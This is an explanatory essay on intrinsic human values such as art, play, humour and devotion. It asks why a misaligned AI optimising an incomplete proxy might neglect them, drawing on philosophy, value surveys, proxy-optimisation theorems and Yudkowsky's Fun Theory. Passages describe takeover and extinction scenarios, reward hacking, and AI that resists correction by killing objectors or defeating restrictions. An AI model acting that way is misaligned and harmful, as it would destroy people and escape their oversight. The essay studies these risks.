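# Art, play, humour, religious devotion and other intrinsic human values that a rogue AI might neglect

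## What it means to value something for its own sake, and what people value that way

Intrinsic values are things people value for their own sake, apart from their effects. Familiar examples are art, play, humour, religious devotion and work on hard problems. Researchers who study AI risk discuss them because a very capable AI system might pursue aims that include none of them, and might change the world so much in the process that little room for them remained. This could happen without malice. How seriously to take the worry depends partly on facts about AI and partly on which things have intrinsic value, an older question in ethics.

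A violinist who plays at weddings for the fee, and would stop if the fees stopped, values playing instrumentally, as a way to make money. One who would go on playing in an empty flat values it intrinsically, for its own sake. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, often call intrinsic value "terminal value". Most working musicians presumably value playing in both ways.

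One way to tell the two kinds apart is to keep asking why. In a dialogue in Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), a violinist named Jordan plays to express emotions, values that for the catharsis, and values the catharsis for the happiness and inner peace it brings. Jordan gives no further reason, so by Jordan's own account playing the violin is a means to happiness and inner peace. Another violinist might value the music for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes the general point that if one thing is good because of a second, and the second because of a third, the chain has to end in something that is simply good.

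The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a different test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked whether it would be good that a thing existed if it existed entirely alone, with no causes, effects or company. Money clearly fails this test. Greenberg (2018), in *Value traps and how to avoid them*, reaches the same conclusion by considering hyperinflation, which can leave banknotes as paper that buys nothing. Moore used his test to argue against the view that only pleasure is good. That view implies that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, and Moore thought this absurd.

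The test has trouble with goods whose value depends on their surroundings. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, gives the example of someone who thinks pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. Without the person, there is nothing left to judge. On a strict definition, the value of such pleasure is therefore not intrinsic. Hurka prefers a looser definition, which counts whatever part of the world's goodness is located in the thing, even if that goodness depends on the thing's relations to other things. The looser definition suits the values discussed here. People value jokes and prayer for their own sake, even though a joke seems worth nothing with nobody to get it and a prayer is hard to imagine with nobody praying.

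Moore asked what is good in itself, and philosophers' lists of goods mostly address that question. Greenberg, who founded the website Clearer Thinking, asks instead what a person in fact values for its own sake, and treats this as an empirical fact about that person's brain. Surveys address this second question.

### A machine with other aims

A rogue AI is an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions it alongside a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi forever. The aims of these machines give no weight to paintings, so the machines would neglect them. Neglect here means failing to protect or promote a value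 because one's aims give it too little weight or none, without any hostility to it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is his answer to the natural objection that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to care about paperclips. The thesis depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, since that skill can serve any end.

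Bostrom's view allows that a fully rational being would see that paperclips are not worth a universe, because a machine could be good at planning without being fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that move anyone who truly grasps them, and a machine might plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

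Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very dim system might be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open which goals companies' actual methods will tend to produce. Bostrom also wrote that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values. He wrote this in 2012, before AI systems learned from enormous quantities of human writing, and the claim is much more disputable than the thesis itself.

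### Philosophers' lists

In 1973 the American philosopher William Frankena published one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, wisdom, beauty and aesthetic experience. Its moral goods are virtue, love, friendship and a just distribution of good and bad. The remaining items are harmony in one's own life, power, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure, novelty and a good name.

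Art is well represented on Frankena's list, and working on hard problems fits under achievement and perhaps adventure. Frankena deliberately left out communion with God because he thought it fell under knowledge and love. The list doesn't include play or humour.

One could find room for them. Play is an activity, jokes give pleasure, and "activity" and "pleasures" are both there. But a reader who already knows that play matters can file it under some broad heading on almost any list, and it is exactly this knowledge that a machine might lack. Alignment writers quote the list to argue that the things people value do not reduce to one another, or to any rule short enough for a programmer to write out. Even the "etc." with which it closes assumes a human reader, who fills it in without noticing, with a childhood and a sense of humour to draw on. A system whose aims consisted of the written items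 would have nothing to put there. (On a strict reading the "etc." probably extends only the last group, the one about reputation and esteem, so Frankena may not have meant to leave the whole list open. This hardly helps, since play and humour are missing either way.)

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (Tollefsen, 2020) quotes the passage on play, where Finnis describes it as performance with no point beyond itself. Finnis adds that a certain kind of moralist may overlook this good, though an anthropologist would not. Humour is not on the list, but swapping jokes is one of his examples of a friendship that exists for the sake of play.

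Finnis later decided, in the 2011 postscript to the second edition, that a better description of the good of play was "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", in work as well as in games. According to *Vignettes of insight*, an article in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*, he now treats play and beauty as parts of two wider goods, knowledge and excellence in performance. The list Finnis shares with Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, as given in NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, similarly groups play with skilled work and aesthetic experience with knowledge.

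How one sorts the items might matter. Tollefsen argues that a child having tea with an imaginary friend is pursuing excellence, since even this game has rudimentary rules that she can follow well or badly. He may be right, but the game does not look much like a pursuit of excellence, and an AI that had learned from chess and the violin to protect excellent performance could easily overlook it.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2020) lists ten "central capabilities" as a basis for political and constitutional thought. Several concern the body and the emotions, and others concern practical reason, relations with people and with other species, and control over one's surroundings. One heading covers play and another covers the senses, imagination and thought, but none is named for religion or beauty. The version that Nussbaum handed out at a lecture in 2004 also mentioned humour, since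 The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that it included being able "to laugh, to play".

So a programmer who used any one of these lists as a machine's complete set of aims would omit something that another careful philosopher thought worth naming. The values most likely to be omitted are also rather ordinary.

### What people report

The best-known surveys of what people value are those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten types according to the goal each expresses. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative ones from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54. Respondents rated each of some 56 values as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme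 importance).

The rankings were very similar across samples. In the 13 national samples, benevolence (helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards the people close to one) came first. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare, including strangers') tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power, in that order. In 83% of samples across all three sets, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average ranking. The main exceptions were the samples of black Africans and students in Fiji and the Philippines, who put conformity at the top and self-direction unusually low.

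None of Schwartz's ten types is play or humour. The closest item in a later Schwartz questionnaire, published by GESIS, is about having a good time, and it counts towards hedonism. The original survey does include religion. The Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map* (2023), which lays out Schwartz's items, includes both "devout" and "a spiritual life". Being devout belongs to tradition, and a taste for variety and daring belongs to stimulation. People rank both types near the bottom, though they contain some of the values most relevant here.

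The ranking is relative, so a value can come ninth out of ten and people might still miss it a great deal. Schwartz and Bardi also tentatively suggest that the order reflects what groups need to hold together, and that parents and teachers everywhere instill helpfulness because a society fails without it. If that is right, a low rank may reflect how useful a value is to the group more than how much people cherish it.

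The method has other limits. People may pay lip service to values, although Schwartz and Bardi cite many studies in which these ratings correlated with behaviour such as voting and religious observance. They also concede that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit part of the world's population, and six of their samples gave muddled data. The most important limit here is that psychological research often does not separate intrinsic from instrumental value, as Clearer Thinking points out. Churchgoing, for example, might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence all at once, according to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023). A high score on any of those would not show whether someone goes to church for the sake of God or for the company.

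Greenberg tried to measure intrinsic values directly, using a method described in Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018). Participants read a short explanation of the concept, took a quiz on it, and then sorted 60 values into those they did not hold, those they held only as means, and those they would hold even if nothing further came of them. Greenberg excluded about 30% of the data because those participants seemed not to have understood the concept, which left 215 people.

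Of these, 77% said that they valued their own happiness intrinsically. In the US sample, according to Greenberg's talk, 74% intrinsically valued their own happiness, 63% being loved, 60% humans being kind to each other, and 57% people having the freedom to pursue what they choose. It is a little surprising that the share for happiness is not higher. Either about a quarter of people value their own happiness only as a means to something else, or a fair number of those who passed the quiz were still confused.

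The study included statements about God and about beautiful things continuing to exist, but neither the article nor the talk gives the share of people who chose them. A follow-up, Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019), surveyed 321 people in the US about 92 candidate values. Its four statements on spirituality correlated with being conservative (0.49), and its two on beauty correlated more weakly with being progressive (0.23). The article prints the statements for a dozen of its 22 categories, none of which is about play or jokes. The closest is probably one about expressing oneself creatively.

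The samples are small and unusual. Greenberg recruited the first partly through his own Facebook page and a group for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He says to treat the results very cautiously, because introspection about intrinsic value is so easy to get wrong. Someone imagining a useless heap of gold coins may still be picturing the statue they could cast from it. People can also feel warmly about something without valuing it in this sense. Greenberg's example is kittens playing with yarn, which delight people who would not, on reflection, want to fill the universe with them. The surveys do support the modest claim that people report many intrinsic values and differ about them. They provide almost no evidence about play and humour, mainly because the questions didn't cover them.

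### Whether it all comes down to pleasure

Hedonists think these lists are far too long. In their view, only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, and art, games, jokes and worship matter because people enjoy them or find comfort in them. Epicurus held this view, and Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick worked it out in detail. It has some appeal, since Jordan's chain of reasons ended in happiness and a joke that amuses nobody is a poor joke. If hedonism is true, an AI could bring about a future without art or games and nothing of intrinsic value would be lost, as long as there was just as much pleasure.

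One objection to hedonism is that pleasures such as drinking beer and solving a crossword have nothing in common. Hurka gives the hedonist's answer, which seems adequate. Sounds that differ in pitch and timbre can still be ranked by loudness, and pleasures might share pleasantness in the same way.

Pluralists, who think there are several intrinsic goods, can better explain cases where a life has plenty of pleasure but lacks something else. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that stimulates the brain to give the illusion of any activity, along with the enjoyment of it. On the hedonist's view, a whole life on the machine would be ideal, but most people do not want one. Hurka thinks this is because the machine cuts its users off from reality, so that they have mostly false beliefs and never achieve anything. He also mentions Freud, who refused painkillers at the end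 of his life so that he could think clearly, and argues that such preferences are common.

A hedonist can reply that our distaste for the machine may come from long experience of comfortable illusions that ended badly. If so, it is poor evidence about an illusion that never ends. That seems a fair point about snap judgements, but it works less well on Freud, who knew what he was giving up. The hedonist has to say either that Freud chose wrongly or that thinking clearly somehow gave him more pleasure.

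Alignment writers add an argument that considers what a very powerful system would do if it wanted only happiness and could choose any means. It would produce enormous numbers of brains and set each one to maximum happiness. It would not provide freedom, which can seem to be only a means to happiness because a little more of it usually makes a person a little happier. Nor would it provide play, because a game of cards is a decent way to enjoy an evening but produces far less enjoyment than adjusting the brain directly. Anyone who recoils from that outcome values something besides pleasure.

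This undermines the claim that pleasure is all that people actually value, though it does not refute hedonism as a theory of what is good, since a determined hedonist can welcome the brains. Greenberg's figures are further evidence against that claim. Even among effective altruists, whose distinctive values all concerned happiness and suffering, 44% reported that they intrinsically valued believing true things, and 42% reported the same of continuing to learn. Hurka sees no good reason why the truth about value should be simple, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to shorten the list.

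### Sharing a value and respecting it

If play is worth keeping, we might hope that an AI would *share* the value, which means playing for the sake of playing, or that it would *respect* the value by leaving people room to play.

Valuing something for its own sake and protecting it for other people who value it can each occur without the other. A town council whose members all hate football may keep up the pitches because residents like to use them, and a government of unbelievers may protect churches. But a collector who loves paintings may lock them all in a vault. Similarly, an AI that loved music for its own sake could fill the world with its own music and leave no people to play or hear any.

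Hurka describes a related distinction between producing a good and respecting it. Some philosophers think that goods such as life and knowledge give us a duty to bring about more of them and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy them. Nussbaum's approach is close to the idea of respect. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) argues that a society owes its members real opportunities, which they may take up or not as they choose. A state that followed this approach would make sure that people could play without making them do so, and it would not need to enjoy play itself.

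This is mildly encouraging for someone worried about a rogue AI, because respecting what people value seems less demanding than having a sense of humour. But it still demands a lot, because people need free time, somewhere to play and usually other people, and an AI could use up all of these without forbidding play.

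## How an AI with other aims comes to neglect a value

Games take free time, floor space and other people's company, all of which have many other uses, so an AI that gives no weight to games will usually use them for something else. Suppose that an AI controls a budget of 100 units of resources, and that people have so far given 25 units each to comfort, art, play and devotion. Formal models of the problem call these four attributes, meaning the separate things that make a state of the world good. Suppose also that the AI's proxy objective, the aim that stands in for what people want, counts only comfort and art.

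Moving one unit from play to comfort raises comfort to 26 and lowers play to 24. This is pure gain by the AI's aims, because the proxy rises with comfort and does not change with play. The same holds for every unit after that, including the last. If the AI treats comfort and art alike and sees diminishing returns to each, it ends at 50 for comfort, 50 for art, and nothing for play or devotion.

An AI that pursues comfort would sacrifice play only if resources were scarce, since otherwise it could add to comfort and leave play alone. The neglect also depends on play not contributing to what the AI's proxy measures. If people painted better after an afternoon of cards, an AI whose proxy included art would keep some card games going, though only as many as the painting needed.

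### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) state this reasoning in general form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Increasing any attribute raises people's utility but also uses more resources, so some combinations are out of reach. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the AI keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

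They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. This is because, if play were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise comfort. That would improve the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum may be tolerable, so they identify two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that a change that goes far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because trades between attributes that are worthwhile at first become bad ones later. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute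 has a low enough minimum. When both hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy takes utility below any chosen level.

Their example is a system that recommends content online, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly, as it eventually does whichever pair of attributes the designers choose. The early rise is worrying because a short trial would look like a success.

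In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks that the compactness condition does not capture what goes wrong. He imagines a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose total value is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, the total has risen slightly, from 4, even though no beauty is left. The limit at zero prevents a worse result. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can surely do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

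His point about floors matters for values like play. Nobody can play a negative number of games, so the natural floor is zero, and the theorem about unlimited damage seems a poor fit. Pain is different, since there might always be more of it. The theorem that omitted attributes sink to their floors still applies to play. How bad it is to have no play depends on how one scores the total value of a world.

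### Freezing attributes and changing the proxy

In one of two repairs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe, the AI must keep every attribute outside the proxy at its present level. Play and devotion would then stay at 25 each, and the AI could only rearrange the 50 units that already go to comfort and art. With a suitable proxy, any improvement by the AI's standards would then be an improvement by people's standards too. But the AI would have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, and designers who could list them could have included them in the proxy to begin with.

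The other repair is to replace the proxy at regular intervals, though this guarantees nothing by itself. In the worst case, the AI could ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before the first review, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, so that it lowers play only to free resources that it then uses, and that it changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. At each review, people can then give it a proxy made of the attributes that would currently add the most utility per unit of resources. As play becomes scarcer, another hour of it adds more utility, so play eventually enters the proxy. If the AI also freezes everything outside the current proxy, and people choose the proxies well, the world converges on the best state that resources allow.

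The reviews work only while people can still change what the AI pursues, so they have to succeed before it goes rogue. People can no longer correct a rogue AI, so its proxy stays fixed, and this is the case in which the attributes left out of the proxy fall to their lowest possible levels.

### The right values at the wrong rates

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Dovetail Research, 24 August 2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues test whether an AI would be safe if its designers left out nothing that people value. They assume that training makes the AI value every attribute that people care about, and that it always prefers more of each to less. The AI can be wrong only in the rates at which it will exchange one attribute for another.

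The theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states in which having more of one attribute means having less of another. It shows that, when the possible states are bounded, every point on the frontier is the favourite of some AI of this kind. So if people would regard even one of those points as terrible, there is a possible AI that values everything they value and would steer towards it.

In one example, an AI runs a restaurant's kitchen and its ingredients budget. It cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. For some exchange rates between meals and satisfaction, the AI chooses to serve as many meals as possible, with no customer satisfaction at all. Other things equal, it would prefer satisfied customers, but satisfying them would mean giving up too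 many meals.

How the AI spends the budget of 100 depends heavily on the details of its values. Suppose that it values all four attributes and trades them at constant rates, but rates a unit of comfort at 1.1 and a unit of anything else at 1. Every unit then does the most good, by the AI's measure, when spent on comfort, so a 10% error sends the whole budget there. Now suppose instead that the value of each attribute grows as the logarithm of its level, so that returns diminish, and that the AI gives devotion a tenth of the weight it gives each of the others. Devotion then shrinks to about 3 units, but not to zero.

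| The AI's aims | Comfort | Art | Play | Devotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Counts only comfort and art | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts all four at constant rates, comfort 10% too high | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts all four with diminishing returns, devotion at a tenth | 32 | 32 | 32 | 3 |

An AI that values everything at least reaches the frontier, so it wastes nothing. Cross and colleagues also find that it can bring about the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has a rather unnatural shape.

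They prove similar results for an AI whose values match people's in almost every state. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, which together allow four settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, 0. The AI gives the first three the same ratings as people do but rates the collision 1, so it chooses the collision.

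### Three forms of neglect

In the budget example, people survive in comfort but have nothing to play. A value can also disappear because the people who held it die. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson) sets out the usual argument for how this could happen, without endorsing it. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, since concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with an imperfectly specified goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart, because it can use almost anything as a resource. People depend on those surroundings and on their own bodies, so they die if the AI goes far enough. They would probably object before then, which might give the AI a reason to kill them first. Restrictions on what the AI may do will fail if it is powerful enough.

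This form of neglect destroys art, play and devotion together, whatever the AI thinks of them. It applies better to a paperclip maximiser than to an AI that values human comfort, because such an AI has some reason to keep people alive.

In other cases people survive, but the AI gives the value too little weight or none. For example, play gets nothing in the budget and devotion gets 3 units.

The remaining possibility is an empty substitute, which produces the feeling or outward sign of a value without the value itself. For example, someone might feel they had discovered something when they had discovered nothing. Substitutes arise when the proxy measures a sign of the value. Neth describes a university department that measures its research by counting publications. At first the research improves. Then the researchers stop caring whether their papers are original or significant, and flood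 the journals with variations on the same paper, which keeps the count rising.

Even slightly confusing means with ends may be enough to make an AI neglect a value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a useful intermediate state and, from there, a final goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state, the agent does best on average by staying there forever instead of going on to the goal. By the same logic, a system that received a small reward for the excitement people feel just before a discovery might keep them excited forever and never let them discover anything.

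Substitutes are also the hardest form of neglect to correct by changing the proxy. People who review an AI's work can see that devotion has dropped from 25 to 3, but with a substitute, the measurements they would check look good.

### Whether the theorems show that neglect is likely

Cross and colleagues concede that their proofs that a bad AI is possible are weak evidence that anybody will build one. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however closely its values must match people's. They construct it by copying human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI ranks that state highest. They admit that training would not naturally produce this proxy, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the required match is close.

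Estimating how likely the bad cases are would require a probability for each set of values that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so one could treat simpler values as more probable. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and one can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes by choosing the language. Cross and colleagues leave the question open.

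The objection is weaker against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because their theorem about floors covers every proxy that leaves something out and every way of pursuing it to the end. The theorem may not apply to a real AI, though, since its aims might not leave play out completely and it might not optimise that hard.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that catastrophe is the normal result. It argues that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that judges an AI by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. The argument counts the bits of information about people's preferences that a safe objective would have to contain. The objective must contain enough to pick out a safe outcome and, since most particular outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, a great many alternatives.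 For an AI that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives.

The main theorem assumes that the AI cannot infer how good one outcome is from how good any other is. Human preferences often do allow such inferences. Someone who enjoys chess on Tuesday will probably enjoy it on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues account for this by extending the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value. They argue that the number of alternatives would still be huge, but the extension treats the groups as independent of one another. A system that could generalise from chess to bridge, and from bridge to games nobody has invented yet, might need far less information than they estimate.

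There is good evidence that proxies often go wrong, and much less that they go wrong disastrously. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes decades in which AI systems have surprised people, with one flawed proxy following another. But Marklund and colleagues observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

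Kovarik and colleagues doubt that simple models could ever settle the matter. They say a model that tests the argument for extinction must allow almost everything in it to be dismantled, and can't have concepts like happiness as basic ingredients. For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy, and it is hard to meet all these demands at once. The budget of 100 explains how neglect happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often. It is far too simple by their standard, since comfort and play are its basic ingredients.

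### Objectives that nobody wrote

The other main objection is that current AI systems do not have a list of attributes written by a programmer. Developers train them on human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, claims that conveying our intentions to a computer was impossible ten years ago and is now possible. This is plausible as a claim about understanding, since a current chatbot can explain quite well why people would miss games. But a system can understand a value without pursuing it, and whether it neglects that value depends on what it pursues.

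In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the Berkeley researcher Anca Dragan describes how her field moved from writing objectives to learning them from people, which she says has not solved the problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) explains that a trained system still has a proxy, made up of the score that training improves and the data on which that score is measured. For a self-driving car, imitating human drivers is a natural proxy for driving safely and comfortably, but the car can get better at imitation while getting worse at what people wanted. More capable models can also exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the intended goal.

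Even perfect data might not be enough, according to *Why Agent Foundations?*. A system could learn a target that matched people's judgements during training but differed from them in new situations. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Marklund and colleagues state that their results cover objectives learned from data. They concede, however, that companies often stop training early and release the system with its parameters frozen, and that a frozen system is not explicitly maximising anything while people use it. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave this question to future work.

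Learning from human writing probably changes which error to expect. Whether AI systems take their values from that writing is a separate question, but a system that did would be unlikely to omit play altogether, because play appears throughout it. The system could still easily give play the wrong weight. If so, the restaurant example is a better guide to future AI than the example of the proxy with two attributes missing.

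### Limited optimisation

All of the worst results above come from pushing a proxy to its extreme, which suggests building AI systems that stop before that point. An AI that moved only ten units of the budget, taking five each from play and devotion, would leave those two attributes at 20 each and the other two at 30 each.

Marklund and colleagues prove that some intermediate amount of optimisation does better than no information at all, even when the objective contains very little about what people want. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. An untrained humanoid robot is harmless because it cannot do anything but fall over, while a superintelligent one with the wrong objective is catastrophic. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its earlier behaviour during later training and by stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that some suitable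 objective and amount exist, not how to find them, and an AI held back in this way may also do less good.

Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses from, say, the best tenth of its available actions rather than always taking the best one. This should work well when the AI's mistakes are rare. If its values match people's except that it rates one terrible state very highly, actions leading to that state will make up a tiny part of the best tenth, so the AI will seldom choose them.

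Quantilization works less well when the proxy leaves out a value. Suppose all possible divisions of the budget of 100 are equally likely beforehand, and a quantilizer ranks them by the sum of comfort and art, then picks at random from the best tenth. Every division in that tenth gives comfort and art at least 80 units between them, so play and devotion, which used to share 50, get at most 20. That is much better than nothing, but an AI that repeatedly chose this way, each time dividing what was left, could still use up most of what remained for play and devotion.

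## Challenge, novelty and boredom

Some values are hard to divide into units because they depend on how a life changes over time. Most people would get much less out of a tenth afternoon with the same jigsaw than out of the first, even though both take the same amount of time. An AI could therefore keep all 25 units of play in the budget and still create a future in which everyone does the same jigsaw forever.

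Eliezer Yudkowsky has worried about futures like this since at least 2002. He is an American researcher who was among the first to argue that a very capable AI could destroy what people value. He gave the name Fun Theory to the question of what would make a very long life in a very good world worth living, and wrote a series of essays about it in 2008 and 2009. The word "fun" is slightly misleading, since the theory has room for work that is frustrating for years. His central claim is that people need to solve hard problems themselves and learn something new from them.

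### Why difficulty matters

Yudkowsky starts from the old prediction that machines will do all the work and people will fill their time with computer games. Games contain difficult tasks. If difficulty were only a drawback, a second program could take over whenever the player got stuck, or, more simply, the game could be made easy. Taken to the limit, the game would become a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. Hardly anyone wants that, so difficulty must be part of what people want from a game. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, Yudkowsky applies this to life in general. He argues that a good future would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than abolish work.

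Yudkowsky makes an exception for problems where only the result matters. Suppose someone has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and has learned a lot and made good friends doing it. If an alien then offers them a cure for thirty dollars, they should buy it, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the search. But a goal like this cannot give a very long life its meaning, because it ends once somebody achieves it. He thinks a long life also needs goals whose pursuit is itself good.

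The effort also has to be real. A runner wants to beat actual opponents who might have beaten her, and to do it through her own effort. A button that made her win would give her none of this. This resembles Nozick's reasoning about the experience machine, and hedonists would resist both. Yudkowsky answers that he does not want to become a happy blob. That is more a preference than an argument, although plenty of people seem to share it.

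### Table legs and the Rubik's Cube

A person could spend a lifetime on difficult work and still learn nothing after the first year. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character who lives as software in a simulated world, has set up a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than three hundred comic operas, studied the brain for 67 years and proved new results in group theory. He now carves table legs, and after making 162,329 of them he can think of nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

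Peer is perfectly happy, but Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He objects that the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others. Once Peer is willing to edit himself to enjoy this, he might as well edit himself to enjoy noughts and crosses.

Puzzles that do teach something become less interesting once a person has learned what they teach. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot from it, such as sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or the fact that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but these ideas are no longer new. A larger cube, with four squares to a side, adds little. A cleverer person sees sooner that all these puzzles are alike, which suggests that clever people with very long lives would run out of things worth doing.

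Yudkowsky thinks that more intelligent minds would not run out of interesting problems, because they could also understand new ones. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore a person, but it cannot understand a Rubik's Cube. Problems interest a mind when they are neither trivial nor impossible for it, so as the mind improves, some become too easy and others come within reach. In an earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he guessed that the supply of fun grows exponentially with intelligence, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. By 2008 he argued that much slower growth would be enough, since a mind could not exhaust even a supply that grew as the square of its size.

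He cites the Busy Beaver problem, from the theory of computation, as evidence that insights never run out. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of internal states is the most steps that any Turing machine with that many states can take, counting only machines that eventually stop. For one to five states the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can compute the whole series, so each new number seems to require some new idea.

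Yudkowsky calls this argument suggestive but not conclusive, which is fair, because it shows that there will always be more to find out but not that anyone will care. One reader of the essay could not see why solving yet another arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than carving yet another table leg. Yudkowsky partly concedes this, admitting that people might not enjoy studying slightly larger Turing machines for eternity.

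### Which repetitions are boring

People repeat many activities without minding, so Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, tries to work out which repetitions ought to bore us. The question matters to him because he ranks boredom, with sympathy and consciousness, as one of the three human qualities it would be worst for the future to lose.

Playing one level of Super Mario forever would clearly be boring, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly on each attempt. Breathing is just as repetitive, but nobody should want to get bored with it. Yudkowsky exempts breathing, cell division and obedience to the laws of physics from boredom because they are so low-level that they allow almost no variation, and because more interesting activities depend on them.

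He also exempts some very high-level things, such as thinking, caring about other people and changing one's mind in response to evidence. These stay the same in a sense, but they allow an enormous variety of particular thoughts and friendships. If a physicist got tired of learning from evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on the message board 4chan, her life would be new in one way, but she would lose nearly everything that had made her work varied.

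Novelty matters in particular games, problems, works of art and conversations, because people can learn something new from them. These lie between simple acts such as breathing and the general ability to learn. People learn nothing from another breath, and the ability to learn makes the other novelties worth having.

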